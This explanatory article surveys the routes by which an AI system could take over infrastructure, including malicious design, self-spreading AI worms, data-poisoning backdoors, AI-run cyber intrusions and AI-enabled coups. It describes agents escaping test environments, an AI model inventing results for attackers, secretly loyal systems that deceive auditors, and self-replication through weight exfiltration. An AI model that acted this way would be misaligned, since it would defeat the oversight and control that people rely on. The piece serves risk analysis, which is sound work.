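# How an AI system could gain control of infrastructure: malicious design, self-spreading programs, programming errors and training gone wrong

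## What an AI takeover of infrastructure would be, and how the routes to it are sorted

In an AI takeover of infrastructure, an AI system gains control of the systems a society runs on, and people neither gave it that control nor can easily take it back. Infrastructure covers physical systems such as power grids and waterworks, and digital ones such as telecommunications networks and data centres. No such takeover has been documented. Researchers disagree about whether one could happen, and those who think it could disagree about where it would start: with someone who builds a harmful system on purpose, a program that copies itself across networks, an unnoticed programming error, goals that a system picks up in learning, or military training with unintended results. Each of these starts a route, the chain of causes by which an AI system gains control, and each route is named after its first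 cause.

Most of the current argument concerns the kind of AI model behind chatbots. A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and whoever has the weights can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. An agent is a model set up to act by itself over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought and can search it for signs of trouble.

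Developers shape models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training changes it to favour those that earn a high score, called the reward. Sometimes a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the designers scored exactly the right thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is the general word for a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. A misaligned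 model may never control anything. A model that does exactly what a criminal asks is well aligned with that criminal.

### Outages, hacks and dependence

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted all departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled over 7,000 flights. According to AI Edge Briefing (2026), a daily news digest, the transportation secretary blamed overloaded routers and said that the agency's new AI traffic tool had no connection to the equipment that failed. The homeland security secretary saw no sign of a cyberattack. Officials had published no root cause by the next day, but on their account this was an outage, because people lost the use of a system without anything else gaining it. It would still have been an outage if a crash in the AI tool had brought down the routers.

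In a hack, a person gains control. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, cite Stuxnet as a very sophisticated virus that a state made for cyber war. Attackers who use an AI agent to break into a water utility are still hackers as long as they direct the agent and can call it off. The hack becomes a takeover when they no longer can. The line is blurred, since an attacker might want a system that nobody, including the attacker, can call off.

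In gradual dependence, companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because their rivals do, or because they have come to trust the results, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes this as passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control, in which a system's own behaviour undermines oversight. Control lost passively may be just as hard to take back.

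"Loss of control" is the more common term in this literature, but it does not mean exactly the same thing as takeover. Uuk and colleagues use "loss of control" once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which can happen without the system controlling anything. Their own study covers only cases that no human intended, so it leaves out malicious design. They also cite a scale that ranks cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A deviation is low on both, bounded loss of control is severe but soon over, and strict loss of control is severe and lasting.

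A takeover requires, above all, that the AI system keep control over time. A system that blacks out a region for an hour before engineers disconnect it has done grave harm, but it has not taken over. Holding a single data centre for months does count as a takeover, though the scale has no name for a case that is lasting but mild. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) mentions incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. An agent that escapes in this way has gained access nobody gave it, but it has not taken over if its owner can end the run at will.

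### Yampolskiy's matrix

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) published what he believed was the first systematic classification of the ways an AI system could become dangerous. He sorted cases by what caused the danger and by whether it arose before or after deployment, when the system goes into use. Three of the causes are external to the system, namely a person's deliberate act, a person's mistake, and the environment. The fourth, which he labelled "independently", covers changes the system makes to itself. He gave examples for all eight combinations of cause and timing.

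| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a cyber weapon to penetrate networks and disrupt infrastructure | Hackers reverse a sign in the objective of a system meant to cure cancer, and it tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | A programmer leaves a bug in the code, or the designers give the system goals that disregard human safety | The system mishears a spoken command, or a user gives one that is obviously disastrous in retrospect |
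| Environment | Astronomers extract a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the single bit that keeps the system friendly |
| Independently | A "seed" AI improves itself over and over and comes to pursue its own goals | A superhuman system strips out its built-in safeguards as errors of reasoning, or passes every test for years while waiting to take over |

The cells differ greatly in likelihood. Yampolskiy called the flipped bit statistically highly unlikely and included it because its probability is not zero. He also conceded that problems can enter at both stages and that most would fit several cells, so he listed each where he thought it most likely to occur. For systems that improve themselves, he found the line between before and after deployment very blurry and suggested drawing it when the system reaches human-level intelligence instead.

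Deliberate design is the easiest of the five routes to place. It goes in the top row, on the left if the builder intends harm from the start and on the right if someone corrupts a working system.

A programming error belongs in both columns of the row for mistakes. A latent bug is an error in code that goes unnoticed until particular conditions trigger it. The programmer makes the error before deployment and the damage comes afterwards, so Yampolskiy lists bugs in both cells. A misconfiguration is a wrong setting in a system whose code may be correct, such as internet access left open in a test. It is also a mistake, but often one made by the people who run the system rather than those who wrote it.

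Worms fit these categories least well. A worm is software that puts new copies of itself on other computers without anyone's help, so the term describes how it spreads but not how it came to exist or what it does when it arrives. Someone could write an AI worm on purpose or release one by accident, or an agent could start copying itself in pursuit of a goal it had learned. Yampolskiy describes viruses both as software that malicious people write and as an infection that a working AI system catches. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI virus that its makers aim at an enemy's infrastructure and that later strikes the whole world, perhaps by accident, so one program belongs in two rows. An AI system can also spread without being a worm, through self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of a model and its supporting software on another machine. Uuk and colleagues divide this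 task into exfiltration, where a model copies its own weights to an outside server, and adaptation to the new surroundings.

Learned goals could reasonably go in either of two rows, because developers choose a present-day model's training but don't write its goals line by line. The training produces whatever goals the model has. Yampolskiy lists misaligned goals under mistakes in design, but he lists the swearing of IBM's Watson, a habit it picked up from bad data, under "independently".

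The military training route is named more for its setting than for its cause. Yampolskiy classifies robot soldiers and cyber weapons as dangerous on purpose because their makers want them to be, but the military route begins with a result the makers did not want. Turchin and Denkenberger sort by the AI's level of power and by whose agency is involved, and they classify a wrong command to a robotic army as human error. None of the five routes starts in the environment row.

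Turchin and Denkenberger regard Yampolskiy's matrix as a lower-resolution version of their own grid, and they raise a difficulty for both. They write that catastrophic accidents typically combine errors at several levels, from missing regulation and shortsighted management to mistakes by programmers and operators. They still think most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate there. This partly supports naming a route after a single cause, although the main contributor need not be the first one.

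### The AI Risk Repository and its counts

The AI Risk Repository is a database of risks that other authors have catalogued. Researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere launched it in 2024 and have updated it since. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they rebuilt Yampolskiy's matrix. They first split his causes into two variables, one for whether the danger came from inside or outside the system and one for intent. When three of them tried this on a sample of risks, "cause" proved too broad a label for the first variable, since intent and timing also looked like causes. They renamed it "actor" and moved the environment into it from the intent variable. A reviewer later objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, such as a gun used to kill someone, and the team settled on "entity".

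The finished scheme keeps three questions about each risk: whether a human, an AI system or something else caused it, whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" category for descriptions that are ambiguous or cover both answers.

The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team could sort 1,480 of them by cause, and classed 35% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 30% as other. The original shares were similar, at 35% intentional and 37% unintentional, according to MIT Sloan.

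An "intentional" risk is one intended by whichever entity caused it, which can be an AI system, so the label does not necessarily mean "malicious". Slattery and colleagues classed as intentional 52% of the entries about AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, with the AI as the cause in nearly all of them. In the published breakdown, risks that humans cause intentionally add up to about 23% of the total, and these include fraud and propaganda as well as systems built to do damage.

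These shares are proportions of entries in authors' lists of risks, not probabilities. A risk gets more entries when more authors mention it or when they divide it more finely. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. The project turned to a survey for likelihoods. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risk domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those domains are mostly kinds of harm and hazard, such as cyberattacks or false information, so the survey does not rank the routes either.

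Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This label describes the direction and quality of the evidence, and they give no probability. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé explain that probabilities are hard to estimate because the historical record is short, the models change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use.

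### Four steps every route must complete

Classifying the routes by first cause leaves out what has to happen afterwards. Whatever the cause, a route leads to a takeover only if it completes four steps.

1. Something causes an AI system to depart from what the owners of the infrastructure want.
2. The system's behaviour is directed at some end, so that it works around obstacles where a merely broken program would stop or flail.
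3. The system survives attempts to stop it, for instance because copies run on machines its opponents cannot reach.
4. The system gains control of infrastructure and keeps it.

A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It shows why the steps need separate treatment. It has a cause, and its agents may well be pursuing a goal, but people won't try to stop the agents if they haven't noticed them, and the agents may control nothing beyond the computers they run on.

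The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three similar conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. Propensity corresponds roughly to directed behaviour, and capabilities matter most for survival. The environment affects the last step, and the report breaks it down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent already authorised to run commands inside a power company starts much closer to controlling infrastructure than a customer-service chatbot does. A route can be no more likely to succeed than its least likely step.

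The five views differ over which starting point is most likely to carry a system through the remaining steps. Those most worried about deliberate design argue, as Yampolskiy does, that a malicious builder can include every other kind of failure on purpose. Those who fear self-spreading programs think copying matters most, because a program on thousands of machines with different owners has no single off switch. Others point out that large software always contains mistakes, and think that one in the wrong place could give a powerful system access or aims that nobody chose. A fourth group worries about training, which rewards high scores and may leave a model with goals that give it a reason to resist correction. Those most worried about military training observe that armed forces want systems that do damage and withstand attack, and connect them to weapons and networks, so a fault there would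 begin close to the last step. Sceptics reply that at least one step, usually survival or lasting control, fails in practice, so every route ends in a crime or a breakdown that people can repair.

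## The view that deliberate design is the greatest danger

Software runs stock trading, nuclear power plants and traffic lights, and a serious design flaw in it could be disastrous for millions of people. Viruses and spyware are worse than faulty software because the people who write them want to cause damage. Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that malware with real intelligence would bring risks that no existing malware poses. Most AI safety research at the time dealt with systems that turn out badly through poor design, but he thought the most important problem was people who would build a harmful system on purpose.

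### The argument from malice

Yampolskiy's main premise is that a designer who wants to cause harm can build in every other kind of fault. A malicious programmer can plant the bugs that others leave by accident, give a system harmful goals, or make it resist correction. So the worst system that anyone could build on purpose is at least as dangerous as the worst that could come about by accident. He concluded that deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against. He did not explain why defence would be harder, but one likely reason is that a hostile designer can study the defenders' tests and build a system to pass them, which an accidental bug is not designed to do.

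Yampolskiy argued that an objection to AI safety warnings does not apply to systems that are dangerous by design, because their builders choose the design details in order to produce the danger. Critics of AI safety research had answered most such warnings by saying that the supposed dangers were side effects of how someone might happen to build a system, and might never appear in the real one. This is a fair point about accidents, since a fault that depends on the details may vanish when they change.

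The reply is sound, but it explains only part of how a takeover could happen. A malicious designer can build a system that acts against the owners of infrastructure, but whether the system survives and keeps control depends on the designer's skill and on everyone else's defences.

The premise also leaves open how likely deliberate design is. In The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, a shorter version for general readers, Yampolskiy wrote that deliberate design would probably have the direst consequences, but he didn't estimate how often anyone would attempt it. Nearly all large programs contain bugs, while people who want to build a malevolent AI may be rare. Accidents could therefore account for most of the risk, even if the worst accident would do less harm than the worst deliberate design. Including a fault on purpose may also be hard, because a model's goals come out of its training.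 Someone who wants a particular harmful goal has to train for it and may get something else.

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Pistono and Yampolskiy asked who might deliberately build a malevolent AI. They took their approach from computer security, where researchers publish both attacks and defences so that defenders can learn from them. Pistono and Yampolskiy knew of hundreds of papers proposing ways to make AI safe, but none on malevolent AI. They listed eleven kinds of potential builder: militaries, governments, corporations, villains who want to take over the world, hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking suicide by AI, psychopaths who want a place in the history books, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

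They called this list very far from comprehensive and stressed that there could be many attempts. If enough people try, one may succeed even though each attempt will probably fail. But the list gives motives without estimating how many people would act on them, and it includes both national armed forces and a lone individual with hardly any computing power.

Yampolskiy saw few ways to prevent any of it once AI is widespread. Some writers had suggested that a benevolent superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could stop anyone from building a malevolent one if the benevolent one came early enough. He thought this would very likely fail, because the malevolent system might come first or the benevolent one might not be powerful enough. He wrote that very little could be done until the law treats creating malevolent AI as a crime. Lawmakers would then have to define how a malevolent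 AI differs from a more effective weapon.

### Builders who want destruction

If someone builds an AI system to seize infrastructure, whether the result would be an AI takeover depends largely on what the builder wants to happen afterwards. A cult that hopes to end the world would have no reason to include an off switch, so if its system seized a power grid and held it, that would be a full takeover.

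The best-known attempt came in April 2023, when an anonymous user took Auto-GPT, a program that let OpenAI's language models act as agents, gave it goals that included destroying humanity, and named it ChaosGPT. It looked up nuclear weapons on the web, posted messages on Twitter and accomplished nothing. The user may not have been serious, but the episode shows that someone was willing to give such an order almost as soon as the tools existed, and that the models of the time could do very little with it. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the failure is poor evidence of what the same order would lead to now.

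### Builders who want power

Someone who wants to use AI to rule needs a system that obeys them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which it described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time.

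The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers often refuse orders to help with a coup, officials refuse instructions they think unethical, and workers can strike, so anyone planning a coup has to win enough of these people over. If AI systems did these people's jobs and obeyed one person, that check would disappear.

The loyalty could be open. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a country under threat buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenarios begin with someone who wants a much more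 moderate amount of power.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a human spy does. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to arrange this. They worry that secretly loyal systems inside the company could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help build, until armed forces or governments adopt one of those systems.

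They grant that in 2025 this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and that hiding it in a prominent model would have been very difficult. They expect hiding it to become easier as AI takes over AI development, because fewer people would be watching. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data.

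Finally, a few people might keep the most capable AI systems to themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large a workforce these systems could provide by comparing computing power with the human brain. They cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for one brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI did as much with each operation as a brain does, the company could run between one million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies at human speed. They find the upper end more plausible. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a group that used this workforce to build autonomous weapons, or to hack a military's existing ones, might need to control only a fraction of a country's forces.

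Much of this argument depends on conditions that may not arise. Loyal AI soldiers and officials matter only if states give such jobs to AI, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try to seize power this way. They believe that early countermeasures could make the risk very low. For example, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The case for motive is strong, since people have staged coups for centuries without AI, but the case for means is weaker because, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, those means did not exist when they wrote.

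### Corrupting a system that others built

A malicious person can corrupt an existing system instead of building one. Yampolskiy pointed out that a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access could sabotage a system before its release. Outsiders could hack it later, give it false information, or arrange for it to learn from bad data. He also imagined activists freeing a dangerous system from a laboratory because they believe that all intelligent beings should be free. Corrupting an existing system is attractive to an attacker because the system may already have permissions inside a bank or a power company that a new one would have to obtain.

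Researchers have tested the bad-data method, which they call data poisoning. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

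The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model a backdoor, a hidden habit of writing gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behaving normally otherwise. To detect it, they measured perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the phrase as a noticeable breakdown in the writing.

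Training on 100 poisoned documents did not create the backdoor, but 250 created it in models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern when it trained finished models further to comply with harmful requests only if a trigger was present. In the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

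These were simple habits, however. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor could make an agent carry out a harmful task, or whether a more complex behaviour would require more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the main training survives the safety training that developers add afterwards, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German on cue, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the habit.

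A model that writes gibberish on cue could cause an outage, but it would not take anything over. Davidson and colleagues distinguish a backdoor, which produces a few preselected behaviours on rare inputs, from a secret loyalty, which would make a system pursue someone's interests reliably and flexibly. The finding about 250 documents concerns backdoors, so it is not evidence that so few documents could instil a secret loyalty.

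Attackers have also targeted AI companies directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty of them in roughly four days. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, but all of them failed.

### Break-ins carried out by AI

Malicious people already hand much of their work to AI agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first large case to become public. According to the company, a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. From the speed and pattern of the activity, it estimated that Claude had done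 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords and keys that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

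People did even less in some of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In one breach, affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of digital access passes belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did "nearly all of the work". Humans generally still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Attackers linked to the same group broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, which would come close to controlling physical infrastructure.

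That same month, according to SiliconANGLE, Google's threat analysts had still not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but by November they had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion in which Google believes no human took part at any stage. The stolen data appeared to come from French media, entertainment and education websites. The reported share of work done by AI thus rose from 80–90% to 100% within a year, although the two figures come from different companies assessing very different attacks. Google also found that the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces, which would be a serious weakness in a system that had to survive a long effort to find it.

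Such campaigns are also becoming cheap and easy to run. According to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), one hacker allegedly used autonomous agents to breach the websites of more than 100 companies, at an estimated cost of $5,000. Anthropic describes a lone activist who spent a month attacking European political parties and media with stolen access to AI models. It judges that a year earlier, campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators. So it is no longer safe to assume that people who want to cause destruction will lack the skill to do it.

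All of these were hacks rather than takeovers, since none of the reports describes an attacker who tried to stop an agent and could not. Anthropic stopped the activity on its own service partly by closing accounts. Closing accounts would not have been enough in the case Google found, because the attackers also ran models on their own machines, without an account that an AI company could close.

### Would the builder stay in charge?

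The main objection to this view is that malicious builders need their systems to keep obeying them to get what they want. If they succeed, people have taken over, using AI as a tool. Those living under their rule may be no better off than if an AI had taken over. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders with loyal AI could stay in power indefinitely. But the AI would hold only the power the leaders gave it, and they could take that power back.

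One reply is that the builder may lose control. Davidson and colleagues do not assume that anyone will have solved the problem of making AI do what its users intend. If it remains unsolved and nobody notices, someone may stage a coup with systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems seized power themselves. People are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems, so the systems would have to pretend well enough to fool the person relying on them.

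However, someone who seizes power this way would be unusually easy for the AI to fool. The plan replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but they are also the people who could watch the AI and disconnect it. A plotter who needs secrecy also cannot invite outside auditors to examine the system. States have lost control of much simpler things, such as hacking tools that leaked. The disclosed break-ins offer little direct support for this reply. Claude gave the attackers invented findings, which shows that it was unreliable but not that it would turn on its owner.

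If a leader did lose control like this, the leader would have maliciously put the AI in a position to take over, and the AI would then have pursued a goal that nobody intended. Yampolskiy could cite the case in support of his view, because it began with a deliberate act. Someone more worried about training could answer that the same system would have been dangerous even if the people using it had good intentions.

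The other reply is that some builders do not want to keep control of their systems. Doomsday cults are the clearest example. Criminals may be another, since Pistono and Yampolskiy expect them to build systems that act in their place so that they can avoid risk and responsibility. Someone who hopes to deny involvement has a reason to cut every link to the system, including the one that could stop it, and a worm released on purpose might serve that aim.

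Yet people who want destruction have little reason to keep control of infrastructure once they have wrecked it, so even if they succeeded, the result might be a catastrophe but not a takeover. Those best placed to give an AI system lasting control, such as heads of state and the leaders of AI companies, have the strongest reasons to keep that control for themselves. Few people are probably willing to hand control to an AI system, and until recently those few could do little. The $5,000 campaign suggests that they are becoming more capable, at least of break-ins.

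## The view that a self-spreading program is the greatest danger

Some people see self-spreading programs as the greatest danger because no single off switch can stop them. Once copies of an AI system run on thousands of other people's computers, even a builder who wants to stay in charge may be as helpless as everyone else. People who hold this view add that such a program could do enormous harm without great intelligence or any hostile aim.

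Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a virus would need only narrow AI, which is good at a limited range of tasks, to cause a global catastrophe. Such a virus could not improve its own intelligence, but it might surpass people at finding software flaws or writing deceptive emails, and so reach a very large number of machines. The harm would depend on how many machines it affected and what they could do. If it got into the control systems of nuclear weapons, a few machines would be enough. Turchin and Denkenberger think that researchers have neglected this risk, and that it will grow as computers come to control more machinery. They do not discuss who might write such a virus, but remark that there have always been plenty of virus writers.

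### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected just over 60,000 computers. According to the ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to show how weak network security was. The computer scientist Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, considered the motive unknown but found nothing in the code that would deliberately damage a computer.

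Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one computer would slow the computer down and reveal the worm, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before adding another. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy. He therefore programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

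This rule would have done little harm if the worm had tried to infect each computer only a few times, but Morris underestimated how often it would try. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in one night. If all of them had reached the check, the rule would have put about 32 extra copies on that machine (225 ÷ 7). Morris had also designed the worm to disappear whenever someone shut a computer down, which typically happened every week or two, but the copies piled up within hours. Spafford describes the rule differently, saying that one copy in seven never checked for others, but he too thought it was probably the main reason computers became overloaded.

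The worm slowed or crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. The press reported about 6,000 infected machines, but nobody had counted them. In the US General Accounting Office report *Computer Security*, Hoy, Brewer and colleagues (1989) traced the figure to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Someone had then applied that percentage to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

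Morris could not stop the worm, because he had given it no mechanism to end its spread. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message took more than a day to get through. Many sites disconnected themselves, which protected them but cut them off from advice and repairs. Nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole, and some users did not know whom to tell.

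Even so, the worm was gone from most sites after two days. Programmers at several universities took it apart, worked out how it got in, and published fixes. A program with no single off switch can therefore still be stopped, but stopping it takes work by many people on many machines.

### From copying to autonomous replication

The Morris worm could do little except break into computers and copy itself. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, described a much broader ability, which they called autonomous replication and adaptation. They worked at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By their definition, an AI system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things by itself:

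- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by cybercrime
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power
- install its weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately did not require the system to be able to steal its own weights, because someone else might already have leaked or stolen them.

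They worried that it would be hard to put a limit on what a system might do if thousands or millions of copies ran for years. The copies could spend their earnings on more copies, or perhaps train more capable successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm if enough copies committed them. As with the Morris worm, much of the danger would come from the number of copies rather than the ability of any one of them.

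Kinniment and colleagues then gave four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, twelve tasks that the researchers considered easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder ones, an agent had to trick a consenting student into revealing a password, but it researched a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate autonomously. They also warned that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models, and several generations have been released since.

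Anthropic adopted the idea of autonomous replication but put more weight on attack. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic's version included exploiting security flaws and deceiving people, as well as gathering resources and surviving without human help. This made it more like a worm, which takes over computers instead of renting them.

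### Fixed and adaptive worms

Morris gave his worm four ways to break in, including two software flaws and password guessing, and it could infect only two kinds of computer. Defenders therefore had only a few weaknesses to deal with, but they had to find all of them. Administrators at Purdue University repaired the mail program on their machines, but the worm got back into some of them by other routes.

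An ordinary worm's author has to choose its attacks in advance, so the worm dies out once people repair the flaws it relies on. An AI worm could instead examine each machine and work out how to attack it, so repairing one flaw would protect a machine only if it had no other weakness. In Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, University of Toronto professor David Lie says that earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions, while an AI worm can learn.

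Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm of this kind and tested it on an isolated network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). It generated a separate strategy for each target and spread among Windows computers, Linux computers and smaller connected devices. Because it ran an open-weight model on the machines it had broken into, an AI company could not have stopped it by refusing requests to its service, and each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra.

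An adaptive worm still has to find a weakness. Guan and colleagues' worm exploited weaknesses common in company networks, and better maintenance would remove many of them. Lie points out that AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws. But some machines will remain easy targets. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that smart TVs and similar devices are especially vulnerable because their owners and makers repair them less often. A worm could survive on those devices and spread back to better-maintained machines when someone discovered a new flaw in them.

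### Growth and removal

The fear that a worm could spread out of control rests on exponential growth. Suppose, in an invented example, that a worm starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every three days. After 30 days there are 1,024 copies, few enough that people might not notice them. After 60 days, or 20 doublings, there are 1,048,576, half of which appeared in the last three days.

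This calculation assumes that nobody removes any copies. If defenders remove copies after an average of *L* days, and each copy still produces about 0.23 new ones a day (ln 2 ÷ 3), the average copy makes 0.23 × *L* successors before it is removed. The population grows if *L* is more than about 4.3 days, because the average copy then makes more than one successor, and shrinks if *L* is less.

If *N*₀ copies exist at the start, the expected number after *t* days is *N*₀ × e^((0.231 − 1/*L*) × *t*). Starting with 100 copies gives these results:

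| Average time before removal | Successors per copy | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | No limit | About 105 million |
| 10 days | 2.3 | About 260,000 |
| 5 days | 1.2 | About 640 |
| 4 days | 0.92 | About 32 |
| 2 days | 0.46 | Almost certainly none |

The worm is the same in every row, so only the speed of removal determines whether it spreads or dies out. Cutting the average time to removal from five days to four turns growth into decline. If a faster worm's copies doubled every 12 hours, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 17 hours.

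The formula assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines, but a real worm slows down as it runs out of them. An adaptive worm would have a larger supply because it could infect more kinds of machine. It would also be harder to remove for good, because defenders may have to close several ways into each machine to stop it from returning after they delete it.

Adapting to each device takes time, however. Gizmodo reports that Guan and colleagues' worm needed about five days to infect half of the devices in the test network, because it had to probe each one for a way in. The Morris worm infected machines across the United States within hours. Guan and colleagues expect AI worms to get faster as models improve. For now, their slowness gives defenders more time to respond if they notice the worm early. The automated attack that Google described in November 2026 left many traces, so noticing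 a worm may not be the hardest part of stopping it.

### The hardware a copy needs

One objection is that a large AI model needs specialised chips, which most computers lack. Unlike the Morris worm, which could run on an ordinary machine of its day, a leading model could not run on an office laptop. Suitable machines are scarce and expensive, and their owners have good reason to monitor them. If this is right, a worm that depended on a leading model would run out of machines to infect long before it reached a million copies.

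Those who fear worms reply that smaller models may be good enough. *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* (Harper, 2026) reports that the model in Guan and colleagues' experiment ran on a single graphics processor. A worm could also run the model on only some of the infected machines and use the others to extend its reach. Mousicos describes a finding by Anthropic's researchers that a program could split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and use a little of the computing power of each. An agent with money could rent the computing power it needed, as Kinniment and colleagues envisaged.

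These replies weaken the objection, but hardware would still limit how many copies could run and how capable they were. If one working copy took up 15 TV boxes, a worm that captured a million boxes could run only about 67,000 copies. A model that fits on cheap hardware is also likely to be less capable than the best models, many of which have weights that companies keep private. Heavy use of someone else's processor may also attract attention, as it did when people noticed the Morris worm because it slowed their computers.

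### Spreading and controlling

The other main objection is that a program can spread to many machines without controlling anything important. The Morris worm reached military sites and major laboratories, but its main effect was lost working time. It never reached classified systems or the ones that ran military operations. It also crashed computers it ran on, and a worm can't use a crashed computer to control anything.

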